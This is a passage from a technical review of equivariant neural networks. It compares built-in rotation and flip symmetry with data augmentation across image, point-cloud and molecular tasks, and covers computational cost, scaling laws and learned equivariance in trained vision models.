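Built-in equivariance did much better in the experiments of Gerken, Carlsson and colleagues. They projected handwritten digits from MNIST onto a sphere and tested networks on spheres rotated in any direction. The equivariant networks trained only on unrotated spheres, while ordinary convolutional networks trained on randomly rotated ones.

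On classification, the equivariant network had 150,000 weights and the ordinary ones had between 114,000 and 2.5 million. The equivariant network did better on small training sets but stopped improving at about 60,000 images, the size of the original MNIST training set. The ordinary networks kept improving with more rotated copies. With up to 1.2 million training images, a large enough ordinary network matched the equivariant one.

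On segmentation, more training data did not close the gap between ordinary and equivariant networks. The networks had to mark which pixels belonged to the digit, and Gerken and colleagues scored them by the area where the predicted and true masks overlapped, divided by the total area the two masks covered. An equivariant network with 204,000 weights scored 78.3% after training on 60,000 images. Ordinary networks with 218,000, 1 million and 5.5 million weights levelled off well below this. Increasing the training set from 240,000 to 1.2 million images made little difference to their scores, and the largest network did no better than the one with 1 million weights. The equivariant network also scored higher when there were four digits on each sphere, and when pictures of clothing replaced the digits.

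When training and testing both used unrotated spheres, the two larger ordinary networks slightly outperformed the equivariant one, so a lack of capacity does not explain these results. The ordinary networks had difficulty with rotation, which changes the correct mask but not the correct class.

The ordinary networks had another disadvantage, however, because they processed the sphere as a flat grid of latitudes and longitudes, which stretches shapes near the poles as a world map does. Rotating the sphere could therefore change a digit's shape on the grid, and the ordinary networks had to learn these distortions. They did much worse on digits near a pole even without rotation. The equivariant network had the geometry of the sphere built in, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap came from rotation symmetry alone. Gerken and colleagues suggest repeating it with ordinary networks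 designed for spheres.

Their classification result is closer to that of the 2020 study, which found no advantage for equivariant classifiers. But equivariant classifiers have also performed well on flat images of rotated digits. Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on rotated MNIST, a standard test for equivariant networks in which each digit appears at a random angle. The transformer had first trained as a masked autoencoder, learning to fill in missing patches of images.

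| Network | Test error |
|---|---|
| Cohen and Welling's group-convolutional network | 2.28% |
| Harmonic network | 1.69% |
| Fine-tuned masked autoencoder | 1.14% |
| Weiler and Cesa's steerable network | 0.68% |

The transformer had no built-in rotation symmetry, yet it made half as many errors as the first group-convolutional network. It still made about two-thirds more errors than the best equivariant network in Gruver and colleagues' 2022 comparison. The transformer was also pretrained on many other images, so the networks were not trained on the same total amount of data. The result shows that pretraining on general images can make up for much of a missing symmetry, even on a task that suits equivariant networks especially well.

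### Newer comparisons on photographs and point clouds

In 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared their rotation-equivariant Mamba network with an ordinary one on ImageNet-100, a set of 130,000 training photographs in 100 classes. Both networks used 4.9 billion FLOPs per image, but the equivariant one had 10 million weights and the ordinary one 30 million. The researchers trained both with different ranges of random rotation, then tested them on the same photographs upright and after quarter-turns.

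| Rotation in training | Ordinary, upright | Ordinary, turned by 90°, 180° or 270° | Equivariant, all four positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.96% | 74.86–76.84% | 88.54% |
| Up to 30° either way | 87.80% | 75.72–77.82% | 88.58% |
| Up to 120° either way | 86.52% | 79.12–84.20% | 88.44% |
| Up to 180° either way | 86.50% | 85.00–85.34% | 88.48% |

Augmentation removed most of the ordinary network's weakness on rotated photographs but lowered its accuracy on upright ones by about 1.5 percentage points. The equivariant network did not have this trade-off. When neither network trained on rotated images, the equivariant network was only 0.58 points more accurate on upright photographs.

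The augmentation and the constraint covered slightly different symmetries. The ordinary network had to learn from photographs at every angle in the range, while the constraint guarantees equivariance only for quarter-turns. Augmenting with quarter-turns alone would match the constraint more closely. The experiment also used only one dataset size, so it measures accuracy with a fixed amount of data, not how many examples the constraint saves.

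Zhao and colleagues also tested an ordinary Mamba network with orbit averaging during both training and testing. To keep the computation equal, they had to halve its width, and accuracy fell to 84.50%. A slightly wider version, with the same number of weights as the equivariant network, used more computation but reached only 85.46%. Adly used orbit averaging to make the model equivariant, but in a deep network it is a much weaker substitute for equivariant layers, because the network doesn't combine information from the four copies until the end.

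The benefit of the constraint varied with the type of image. In segmentation, the smaller equivariant Mamba network scored 59.5% on aerial photographs of Potsdam, compared with 53.2% for the ordinary one. On the everyday scenes of ADE20K, it scored slightly lower, 39.5% against 40.2%. Zhao and colleagues measured how much the typical positions of the classes changed when they rotated the images. Rotation changes these positions more in street scenes, where sky is usually at the top, than in aerial photographs, where a roof can be anywhere. The measure ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 for four sets of everyday photographs and was at most 0.05 for the aerial and medical sets, where the equivariant network gained most.

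*Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (Vadgama, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of one architecture, Rapidash, on three-dimensional point clouds. Rapidash can be equivariant to both rotations and shifts or to shifts alone. Using one architecture for both cases removes many of the differences that usually complicate comparisons. The more constrained versions did better when the constraint fitted the geometry of the task. Giving the less constrained versions more capacity narrowed the gap but did not close it.

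However, adding information about orientation consistently improved performance. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) describes how this works on ModelNet40, a dataset of everyday objects. The strictly equivariant version receives the direction the surface faces at each point. The other version also receives a fixed global frame, which indicates the object's orientation and breaks the symmetry. This can help if objects usually appear in a standard pose, since a strictly invariant classifier can't use that information. So the best model in such a comparison may use equivariant layers without being equivariant as a whole.

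### Why the results differ

The studies test very different symmetries. Flipping produces only one alternative version of each image, so augmentation soon trains an ordinary network on both. In the simple theory, even a perfect flip constraint can save only about half the examples, and the regularising effect of augmentation can outweigh the constraint's remaining advantage. Randomly rotated copies cover the rotations of a sphere much more sparsely, so a constraint can save more examples there, especially when the output has to rotate with the input.

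The studies also measure dataset size differently. Geiping and colleagues count only original photographs, so their larger datasets contain new objects and scenes. In the spherical experiments, any training set of more than 60,000 images has to repeat digits in new orientations. When the ordinary classifiers catch up there, it is mainly because they have trained on more rotations, which require more computation but no new labelled digits. Catching up would be much more expensive if it required new photographs.

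A rotation constraint can help a network recognise edges and textures in any direction, but whole photographs rarely appear on their side. Augmentation with large rotations devotes part of the training to such images, which probably explains why it reduced accuracy on upright photographs in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Left–right flips do not have this problem, because mirrored photographs are nearly as typical as the originals.

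Training length seems to explain little of the disagreement for simple image augmentations. When Geiping and colleagues increased training from 160 to 640 passes, the value of random crops rose only from 2.59 to 2.74, and that of upside-down flips fell from 1.25 to 1.20. Training length could matter more for 3D rotations, where every additional pass shows the network new orientations.

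## What does built-in equivariance cost, and does it still pay at scale?

Sharing weights across orientations makes a network smaller but doesn't by itself reduce the arithmetic. A change of basis can reduce it, and image transformers that use one now match ordinary transformers on ImageNet with about 60% of the operations. The evidence at much larger scales is less clear. Two scaling studies on 3D data found that equivariant networks use compute more efficiently, but only one found that the advantage grows.

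### Counting weights and multiplications

An ordinary convolution with 3×3 filters that turns $C$ maps into $C$ maps has $9C^2$ weights and does $9C^2$ multiplications per pixel. As in the earlier count for quarter-turns, a group convolution of the same width has $|G|$ times fewer weights but does the same amount of arithmetic, because it still applies every transformed copy of each filter.

The table gives the counts for the eight symmetries of the square.

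| Layer | Maps in and out | Weights | Multiplications per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 64 | 36,864 | 36,864 |
| Group convolution, equal width | 64 | 4,608 | 36,864 |
| Group convolution, about equal weights | 184 | 38,088 | 304,704 |

Matching the number of weights takes about $\sqrt 8$ times as many maps, and therefore about eight times the arithmetic.

Comparisons at equal parameter counts don't account for this extra computation. In a 2023 comparison by Klee and colleagues, rotation-invariant ResNets usually beat ordinary ones of the same size on ImageNet but took far longer to train. The difference in training time per parameter can be extreme in 3D. In *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?*, an equivariant network with 0.5 million parameters took 90 minutes per pass over the data, while an ordinary convolutional network with 111 million took two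 hours.

The linear layers of a transformer follow the same rule. *Platonic Transformers* (Islam, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes every point from several viewpoints, one for each rotation in a group $G$, such as the 12 rotations of a tetrahedron. The weight matrix then consists of $|G|\times|G|$ blocks. Each block depends only on the rotation between two viewpoints, so only $|G|$ of the blocks are different. If the total number of channels stays fixed, the layer has $|G|$ times fewer parameters, but the matrix is as large as before. The network therefore needs as much compute as an ordinary transformer of the same width, while most earlier equivariant designs need more.

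### Removing the repeated arithmetic

A matrix full of repeated blocks does some of its work more than once. Take two features, $a$ and $b$, that trade places when the image flips left to right. An equivariant layer must swap its outputs when its inputs swap, so it has the form

$$\begin{pmatrix}a'\\b'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}p&q\\q&p\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\end{pmatrix}.$$

This takes two weights and four multiplications. Adding and subtracting the two rows gives

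$$a'+b'=(p+q)(a+b),\qquad a'-b'=(p-q)(a-b),$$

which takes only two multiplications. For example, if $p=3$, $q=1$, $a=5$ and $b=1$, the original matrix gives 16 and 8. In the new form, the sum is 4 × 6 = 24 and the difference is 2 × 4 = 8, from which 16 and 8 follow.

The sum and difference are the Fourier basis of the flip group. A flip leaves the sum unchanged and reverses the sign of the difference, so an equivariant layer cannot mix the two. If the network keeps its features in this basis, with half the channels of each kind, every weight matrix becomes block-diagonal, with two blocks on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This halves the number of weights and multiplications. In *Flopping for FLOPs*, Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025) built image networks this way. Their first layer applies symmetric and antisymmetric filters to each patch to produce the two kinds of feature.

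Nordström and colleagues extended the method to all eight flips and quarter-turns, known as the octic group. Eight features that the group shuffles among themselves split into two sorts of component:

- four single numbers, which each transformation either leaves alone or multiplies by −1, with a different pattern of signs for each number
- two arrows, with two coordinates each, which turn and reflect with the image.

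A layer with $C$ channels holds $C/8$ such sets, so it has $C/8$ numbers of each single kind and $C/4$ arrows. An equivariant layer cannot mix the different kinds, a consequence of a result in algebra called Schur's lemma. It can combine arrows with one another, but it must treat their horizontal and vertical coordinates alike, since a quarter-turn exchanges the two. The layer therefore needs four matrices of size $C/8\times C/8$ and one of size $C/4\times C/4$, which it applies twice, once to each coordinate. The counts are

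$$\text{weights: }\;4\Big(\frac C8\Big)^2+\Big(\frac C4\Big)^2=\frac{C^2}{8},\qquad
\text{multiplications: }\;4\Big(\frac C8\Big)^2+2\Big(\frac C4\Big)^2=\frac{3C^2}{16}.$$

An ordinary layer with $C$ channels has $C^2$ weights and does $C^2$ multiplications. The octic layer has 1/8 as many weights and does 3/16 as many multiplications. With 1,024 channels, the weights fall from 1,048,576 to 131,072 and the multiplications from 1,048,576 to 196,608.

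Larger groups would save more. For the $4n$ rotations and reflections of a regular polygon with $2n$ sides, the number of multiplications would fall by a factor of $4n^2/(2n-1)$, which approaches half the group's size. Nordström and colleagues only sketch this case, and larger groups of this kind do not map a square pixel grid onto itself.

### Why the speed gains are smaller

A graphics processor spends time moving numbers to and from memory as well as multiplying them. Suppose a linear layer processes $B$ tokens, with $C$ input and $F$ output channels, and stores each number in $P$ bytes. The operations it performs per byte moved, known as its arithmetic intensity, are

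$$\frac{2BCF}{P(BC+CF+BF)}.$$

The octic layer divides the numerator by 16/3, but it shrinks only the weights, $CF$, in the denominator, because it still has to read all the inputs and write all the outputs.

Nordström and colleagues timed a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs on 64 images at once, using 16-bit numbers. The weights make up only about 6% of the data moved, so storing an eighth of them reduces the total by about 5%. The arithmetic intensity falls from 770 to 150 operations per byte, just below the 156 required in theory to keep an Nvidia A100's arithmetic units fully busy. The octic layer ran 2.6 times as fast as the ordinary one, about half the speedup that the operation count suggests. Wider layers do more arithmetic for each number they move, and with 8,192 inputs and 32,768 outputs the speedup rose to 4.6 times.

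The same pattern appears in whole transformers. Here every block is octic, and the speed is for inference with 16-bit numbers.

| Transformer | Width | Reduction in operations | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 1,024 | 4.58× | 1.32× |
| ViT-H | 1,280 | 4.58× | 1.47× |
| ViT-G | 1,664 | 4.88× | 1.91× |
| ViT-e | 1,792 | 5.01× | 2.37× |
| ViT-22B | 6,144 | 5.18× | 3.54× |

The GELU steps convert the features out of the Fourier basis and back. A custom GPU program kept the extra time this takes to about 2% at a width of 1,024.

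In small networks, the overhead of equivariance can outweigh the time saved by doing fewer operations. At a width of 256, Nordström and colleagues' octic version of a two-layer block took 142 microseconds, against 128 for the ordinary block. The flip-equivariant versions of ViT-S and ConvNeXt-S, a small convolutional network, were 8% and 19% slower than the originals, despite needing little more than half the operations. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) reports no visible computational benefit in transformers with at most 0.5 million parameters.

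### Does accuracy survive the saving?

Bökman and colleagues trained flip-invariant versions of three families of image network on ImageNet. They kept each original network's training recipe and width, and at that width the flip-invariant version had about half the weights and operations.

| Network | Ordinary | Flip-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-H | 84.6% | 84.4% |
| ViT-L | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| ViT-B | 83.1% | 82.2% |
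| ConvNeXt-L | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 82.0% | 81.3% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 79.7% | 76.8% |

The largest networks lost little or no accuracy, while the smallest lost several points, and the flip-invariant ViT-S never trained successfully. Bökman and colleagues suggest that the training recipes regularise too heavily for networks with so few weights. They did not tune the recipes and trained each network only once, so this explanation is untested. The speed gain was 16% for ViT-H, 19% for ConvNeXt-L and 59% for the largest ResMLP, which consists almost entirely of linear layers.

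The octic transformers save more computation. In the versions that Nordström and colleagues trained for their main results, only the first half of the blocks is octic, and the rest are ordinary. The invariant version converts its features to invariant ones before the ordinary blocks, while the hybrid version lets those blocks break the symmetry. The table counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation.

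| Model | Weights | Operations per image | Images per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H | 632 million | 167.8 billion | 569 | 84.6% |
| Invariant octic ViT-H | 362 million | 104.0 billion | 657 | 84.7% |
| Hybrid octic ViT-H | 356 million | 102.3 billion | 660 | 85.0% |
| ViT-L | 304 million | 61.9 billion | 1,421 | 84.2% |
| Invariant octic ViT-L | 176 million | 38.5 billion | 1,618 | 84.0% |
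| Hybrid octic ViT-L | 171 million | 37.7 billion | 1,615 | 84.5% |

The invariant ViT-H matches the original with 62% of the operations, and both training and inference are 15% faster. The much larger speed gains in the earlier table require every block to be octic, which seems to reduce accuracy. The all-octic ViT-L that Nordström and colleagues trained reached at most 79.5%, almost five points below the ordinary ViT-L.

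Using a smaller model is a simpler way to save operations. The ordinary ViT-L needs only 37% of the operations of ViT-H and is just 0.4 points less accurate. An equivariant network should therefore beat ordinary networks that use about as many operations, not just the one it was derived from. The hybrid ViT-L clearly does, since it is more accurate than the ordinary ViT-L with 61% of the operations. The case for the invariant networks is weaker, because their advantage over an ordinary network of intermediate size would probably be a few tenths of a point, which could be chance variation between training runs.

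The reduction in computation also held when the models were trained without labels. Nordström and colleagues trained the same models with DINOv2, which learns visual features from unlabelled images, and then fitted a linear classifier to the frozen features. On ImageNet, the ordinary ViT-H scored 81.7%, the invariant version 81.9% and the hybrid 82.2%. The invariant and hybrid versions each used 61% of the ordinary model's operations. On ADE20K, a segmentation dataset of everyday scenes, the invariant version did slightly worse than the ordinary model, at 33.9% against 34.7%, while the hybrid reached 35.1%. On VOC2012, another segmentation dataset, all three were within 0.2 points of one another.

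The researchers also tested whether any block-diagonal matrix would work as well, regardless of symmetry. They replaced the hybrid ViT-B's equivariant patch embedding with an unconstrained one, so the later layers kept their block structure but the features entering them no longer had to transform correctly under the symmetry. Accuracy fell from 83.0% to 82.4%. The symmetry therefore seems to help modestly, but the model keeps most of its accuracy with the sparse structure alone.

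### A cost in what attention can represent

The constraint can also rule out some equivariant functions. A transformer's attention layer has several heads, each of which computes a separate attention pattern. With two heads and a flip symmetry, the layer can be equivariant because each head is symmetric or because the heads are mirror images of each other. An ordinary layer could learn either arrangement, but a designer who builds in the symmetry has to choose one before training.

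In *Inherent Trade-offs when Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-head Self-attention*, Ông and Bökman (2026) prove that this choice is unavoidable. The equivariant settings of an ordinary attention layer form many separate families, and an architecture with built-in equivariance and the same number and size of heads can cover at most one of them. For the octic group and eight heads, the number of families grows at least as fast as $C^{64}$, where $C$ is now the number of eight-feature sets in each token. A single equivariant layer can cover all the families if it has $|G|$ times as many heads, but the extra heads remove the computational saving.

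The theorem also supports building the symmetry into the architecture. An attention layer can be exactly equivariant only if its weights follow one of a finite list of patterns. All of these patterns are easy to implement, and Ông and Bökman know of only two that anyone has tried. No one knows how much the restriction reduces accuracy on real images, but the ImageNet results suggest that the loss is small for large models.

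### A scaling law for colliding objects

The ImageNet experiments cover only a few model sizes and one dataset. In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) fitted scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls as the computing budget grows, to a 3D task with an exact symmetry. Each simulated scene contains three to ten rigid objects that fall and collide. The network receives the objects' surfaces at two moments, as triangle meshes, and predicts where each triangle's corners will be at the next moment. Rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole scene, along with the direction of gravity, changes the correct prediction in the same way.

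They compared an ordinary transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has a similar architecture but with this symmetry built in. The training set had 400,000 simulated trajectories, enough for the main experiments to avoid repeating data. For each compute budget between $10^{16}$ and $10^{19}$ operations, they trained several models, some larger and some trained for longer. With $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens (here, mesh triangles), the ordinary transformer needs about $6ND$ operations and the equivariant one about $61ND$, because weight sharing makes each equivariant parameter take part in about ten times as many operations.

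The fitted laws for the mean squared error were

$$L_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{1.27}{N^{0.909}}+\frac{0.202}{D^{0.379}},\qquad
L_{\text{equivariant}}=\frac{0.000282}{N^{0.348}}+\frac{469}{D^{0.734}}.$$

Choosing the best split between model size and training length for a budget of $C$ operations gives

$$L_{\text{ordinary}}(C)=\frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}},\qquad
L_{\text{equivariant}}(C)=\frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

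At $10^{18}$ operations, the ordinary transformer's loss is $1.03/10^{4.824}$, or about $1.5\times10^{-5}$. The equivariant transformer's loss is roughly half that, at $0.14/10^{4.248}$, or about $7.9\times10^{-6}$. By the same formula, the ordinary transformer would need about 12 times as many operations to match that loss. The equivariant transformer did better at every compute budget in the study.

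As the compute budget grew, the best use of most of the extra compute was longer training for the ordinary transformer and a larger model for the equivariant one. Comparing them at the same size and number of training steps could therefore put either at a disadvantage.

A separate experiment fixed the compute budget at $10^{18}$ operations and varied the amount of distinct training data from $2\times10^6$ to $2\times10^{11}$ tokens. Without augmentation, the ordinary transformer fell further behind the equivariant one as the data became scarcer. With augmentation, it did as well as the equivariant one on small datasets, where training repeated examples thousands of times. On the largest dataset, where the model saw each example once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant transformer kept its lead. In this task, augmentation could make up for scarce data but not for the ordinary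 transformer's less efficient use of compute.

The fits are too uncertain to show which transformer would be better at much larger budgets. The two fitted curves cross near $10^{27}$ operations, after which the ordinary transformer would be better. This prediction depends on a difference of 0.032 between the exponents, whose 95% intervals overlap almost completely (0.213 to 0.284 for the ordinary transformer and 0.212 to 0.267 for the equivariant one). If the true exponents are equal, the equivariant transformer keeps its twofold advantage at every budget. If they lie at opposite ends of the intervals and the losses at $10^{18}$ operations are right, the curves could cross as early as $10^{22}$, or the gap could keep growing, depending on which exponent is larger. The fitted law also underestimates the loss of the largest equivariant models, which is another reason not to extrapolate far.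 The largest language models of 2024 used about $10^{25}$ operations, a million times more than the largest run here.

These budgets also count idealised operations instead of time. Brehmer and colleagues found that training time could differ by up to a factor of ten between two models with the same budget, and that the equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently. A difference that large could cancel most of a twelvefold advantage in operations. They expect better software to narrow the speed gap.

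### Does the advantage grow with scale?

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a gap between networks that widens with compute. They trained the networks to predict the energy of a molecule and the force on each atom, using a single pass over 34 million molecules. All four are message-passing networks, in which each atom repeatedly exchanges information with its neighbours, but they differ in how they handle rotation. The table gives the fitted exponent for compute and what it implies for a tenfold larger budget.

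| Network | Treatment of rotation | Exponent | Fall in loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None built in | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Uses vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Uses only distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Uses more detailed directional features | 0.403 | 60% |

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the ratio of the ordinary network's loss to eSEN's by about 1.8. The gap also widened when the researchers measured compute in hours on identical processors, so the slower operations of equivariant networks did not cancel their advantage in this case.

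Augmentation did not change the ordinary network's exponent. When the researchers trained it on 1% of the data for 100 passes without augmentation, it eventually overfitted and stopped following the power law. With random rotations, its exponent was about 0.14, the same as on fresh data, and the gap to eSEN kept growing. Adding a loss on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule also left the exponent unchanged, and each step took six times as much compute.

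Averaging the trained network's predictions over many rotations helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at about 32 rotations. Averaging removes most of the error caused directly by a lack of equivariance, so that error must have been small. Equivariant layers seem to help mainly by giving the network better features to learn with.

But the four networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC uses the positions of four atoms at once, while the ordinary network uses two. eSEN's exponent also improved when the researchers gave it finer directional features, although both versions had the same built-in symmetry. At least part of the trend therefore comes from richer features. The study also has no ordinary transformer for comparison, because the one the researchers tried stopped improving early in training. The equivariant networks were also small; eSEN had at most 3.7 million parameters.

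Theory does not predict such a large change either. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, point out that the ratio of two power-law losses is a power of compute whose exponent is the difference between the two losses' exponents. The advantage therefore grows, stays constant or shrinks with compute depending on the sign of that difference. They estimate that removing the three rotations and three shifts from a molecule with $d$ coordinates raises the exponent for approximation error by a fraction $6/(d-6)$, or about 4% for 50 atoms. The measured exponent for compute was almost three times as large for eSEN as for the ordinary network.

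The collision study gives the better estimate of what symmetry alone contributes, because it compared two closely matched transformers. It found no clear difference in their scaling exponents. The force-field study is better evidence of what happens when designers also use the symmetry to build more expressive features. Neither study tested images, and the ImageNet experiments of 2025 and 2026 did not estimate scaling laws.

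### The case for simpler networks

Many researchers have concluded from the history of the field that if a large network can learn a symmetry for itself, designers might do better to scale up its training than to build the symmetry in. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which Bökman and colleagues quote, argues that methods that exploit growing computing power eventually overtake those that rely on human knowledge of the problem.

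Hardware strengthens this argument. Graphics processors are fastest at large, dense matrix multiplications, which make up most of a transformer's computation. In molecular modelling, the leading equivariant networks instead pass messages between neighbouring atoms and combine directional features through more complicated products. *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?* estimates that this makes them orders of magnitude slower to train than standard transformers. An ordinary transformer can therefore train for many more steps on the same compute budget, which may matter more than having the right symmetry built in.

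The best-known example is AlphaFold 3, which replaced the equivariant part of AlphaFold 2 with a simpler transformer trained on randomly rotated structures. This also made it easier to handle molecules other than proteins. AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading scientific model can do without built-in equivariance, but it is weaker evidence that equivariance would not have helped, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

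chaitjo does not reject equivariance in general. AlphaFold 3 generates structures by diffusion, starting from noise and removing it step by step. Rotating the noise may lead to a different structure, but this does little harm if both structures are plausible. A simulation of moving atoms needs forces that rotate correctly, and equivariant networks were still the best at that task when the essay appeared. Erik Bekkers, one of the researchers behind the Platonic Transformer, replied that equivariant networks also scale better for diffusion when both kinds have the same number of parameters. chaitjo answered that operations or training time would be a more practical basis for comparison. As the counts for convolutions show, equal parameters can mean several times as much arithmetic for the equivariant network.

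Bökman and colleagues argue that learned symmetry is a reason to build equivariance in. If a large network will become nearly equivariant anyway, the designer loses little by imposing the symmetry and can use it to reduce computation. The hardware objection is also weaker for their networks and the octic transformers, because the layers of both are ordinary dense matrix multiplications, only smaller. Their speed gains are largest at the widths where simple transformers are supposed to have the advantage. But the largest octic model that Nordström and colleagues trained was ViT-H, and the 3.5-fold speed gain for ViT-22B comes from timing a network whose accuracy they did not measure.

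## How equivariant and how robust are ordinary vision models after training?

The case for letting a network learn a symmetry depends on ordinary networks actually learning it. Measurements on trained models support this for shifts and slight tilts, and more accurate models tend to be more equivariant to these changes, whatever their architecture. But quarter-turns, upside-down scenes and unusual camera angles still caused large errors in tests published as late as November 2026.

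### Measuring the response to a very small change

The simplest test of invariance is to transform an image and check whether the predicted class stays the same. This test is coarse, because the prediction can stay the same while the class scores change a lot. If the test shifts images only by whole pixels, it can also miss aliasing from nonlinearities such as ReLU, which appears only when an image moves by a fraction of a pixel.

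Gruver and colleagues instead measure how fast the output changes as a transformation begins. Let $g_t$ be a rotation by a small angle $t$, or a shift by a small distance $t$. They transform the image, run the model, undo the transformation on the output, and differentiate:

$$\mathcal{L}f(x)=\frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}\,g_t^{-1}f(g_t x).$$

This is the model's Lie derivative. For segmentation, $g_t^{-1}$ turns the predicted mask back. For classification it does nothing, because the class scores should not change, and the Lie derivative is then the rate at which the scores change as the image starts to move. If a score falls from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first degree of rotation, the derivative is about −0.02 per degree. The local equivariance error is the average squared size of the derivative over a dataset, divided by the number of outputs:

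$$\text{LEE}(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\frac{\|\mathcal{L}f(x)\|^2}{\dim f(x)}.$$

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule. For a layer $h$ followed by a layer $f$,

$$\mathcal{L}(f\circ h)(x)=(\mathcal{L}f)(h(x))+df\,(\mathcal{L}h)(x),$$

so the total error is the later layer's own error plus the earlier layer's error, which the later layer may amplify or dampen through its derivative $df$. This rule lies behind Gruver and colleagues' layer-by-layer results, described earlier.

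An infinitesimal test can miss large failures. In an invariant task, the total change between an image and its quarter-turn is the sum of all the small changes on the way:

$$f(g_{90^\circ}x)-f(x)=\int_0^{90^\circ}\frac{d}{dt}f(g_t x)\,dt.$$

If the derivative is zero at every angle, the model is invariant. But test photographs are mostly upright, so the local error measures the derivative only at angles near zero. A model that gives a score of 0.9 for tilts of up to 20° and 0.1 beyond 45° has a local error of zero on upright photographs. The local error also cannot detect a failure under reflection, because no series of small rotations and shifts turns an image into its mirror image.

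### A survey of 410 classifiers

In 2022, Gruver and colleagues measured the equivariance error of 410 pretrained ImageNet classifiers under small shifts, rotations and shears. The classifiers included convolutional networks, vision transformers and Mixers, which exchange information between patches through ordinary linear layers instead of attention. More accurate classifiers had lower error. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than the others, even to shifts, the symmetry convolution is supposed to build in.

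By the formula above, halving all of a model's scores would cut its error to a quarter without making it more consistent. Two other measures from Gruver and colleagues are therefore a useful check, one of which counts how often the predicted class stays the same. Both used shifts of up to ten pixels and gave similar trends.

A survey of existing models cannot show what causes the trend, because the more accurate models also tend to be larger, with more training data and better training methods. Comparisons within one family of models are more informative. Adding parameters reduced the error in both transformers and convolutional networks, and adding training data reduced it in a network made of linear layers. Zhang's blurring layer, which reduces aliasing, lowered the error of a ResNet-50, but larger models, more data or modern training methods could lower it more.

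For ResNeXt-50, an architecture almost identical to ResNet-50, a better training recipe reduced the error about as much as the blurring layer did. Much of the benefit came from Mixup and CutMix, which blend two training images or paste part of one into another. Neither is obviously related to shifts or rotations, so the lower error seems to come partly from better training in general.

The models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap was larger on images unlike ImageNet's, such as tissue slices and photographs of the retina. This is a problem for anyone who reuses a pretrained network on tissue slices, where rotation symmetry matters more than in ordinary photographs. The gap was about as large for convolutional networks as for transformers.

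A network may also have a low error on unfamiliar images because it hardly responds to them. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022), found that this could explain apparent invariance on images very different from the training data. Networks with random weights sometimes came out as more invariant than trained ones.

### Invariance from the variety in photographs

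If architecture matters so little, the invariance has to come from somewhere else. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* compared trained and untrained versions of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer in 2021 and traced most of it to the training photographs. The measure was

$$\text{invariance}=\frac{b-d\big(f(x),f(gx)\big)}{b},$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of features just before the final classification, $d$ is the cosine distance, and $b$ is the distance between the features of two randomly chosen images. A value of 1 means that the transformation leaves the features unchanged. A value of 0 means that it changes them as much as swapping in a different image would.

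Training on ImageNet increased invariance to shifts and colour changes, left average invariance to zooming about the same, and reduced invariance to rotation and shearing. Augmentation with random crops and flips made surprisingly little difference. A ResNet-18 trained without it was only slightly less invariant to shifts.

The researchers also looked for the transformations that best explain how images of the same class differ. Training made the networks more invariant to those transformations and less invariant to others. Objects in ImageNet appear in many positions and colours, so classifying them requires invariance to both. Invariance to orientation is less useful, and orientation can even help with classification when most photographs are upright.

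The reduced invariance to rotation in the 2021 study is compatible with the survey's finding that more accurate models were less sensitive to rotation. The survey compared trained models with one another under tiny rotations, while the 2021 study compared trained networks with untrained ones and included large rotations.

Random shifts still improved accuracy. The ResNet-18 reached 63.5% on ImageNet without augmentation, 69.1% with random shifts of up to 30% of the image's width and height, and 70.1% with the usual random crops, which also change the scale. So a convolutional network can gain a lot from augmentation with shifts, even though its architecture is meant to handle them. One reason is that equivariant layers do not make the final features invariant. Augmentation also has the regularising effect described earlier, and this experiment does not measure that effect separately.

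Mirror symmetry seems to follow the same pattern. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10 photographs were more equivariant to left–right flips than to up–down flips in every case. They still showed some up–down equivariance without being trained for it.

### Inside the network

Class scores should stay the same when an image is rotated, but how hidden features should change is much less clear. A quarter-turn of the image might rotate each feature map, move it to another channel, reverse its signs, or do all three. Any measure that compares features after undoing the transformation therefore depends on an assumption about how the features change.

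Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, allow the features to change channel. They turn every feature map of the original image and look for the one that best matches a given map of the turned image. For channel $c$, the score is

$$\max_{c'}\;S\big(f(gx)_c,\;g f(x)_{c'}\big),$$

where $S$ measures similarity. They use correlation for $S$, because cosine similarity depends on the average level of activity. For example, the maps (10, 11) and (11, 10) have opposite patterns and a correlation of −1, but their cosine similarity is 0.995.

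In the early and middle layers of a small convolutional network trained on digits, this score was much higher than the similarity within a single channel. The network had learned rotated copies of its features in different channels, much like those built into a group convolution, even when all the training digits were upright. Adding rotated digits to the training set made a clear difference only in the late layers.

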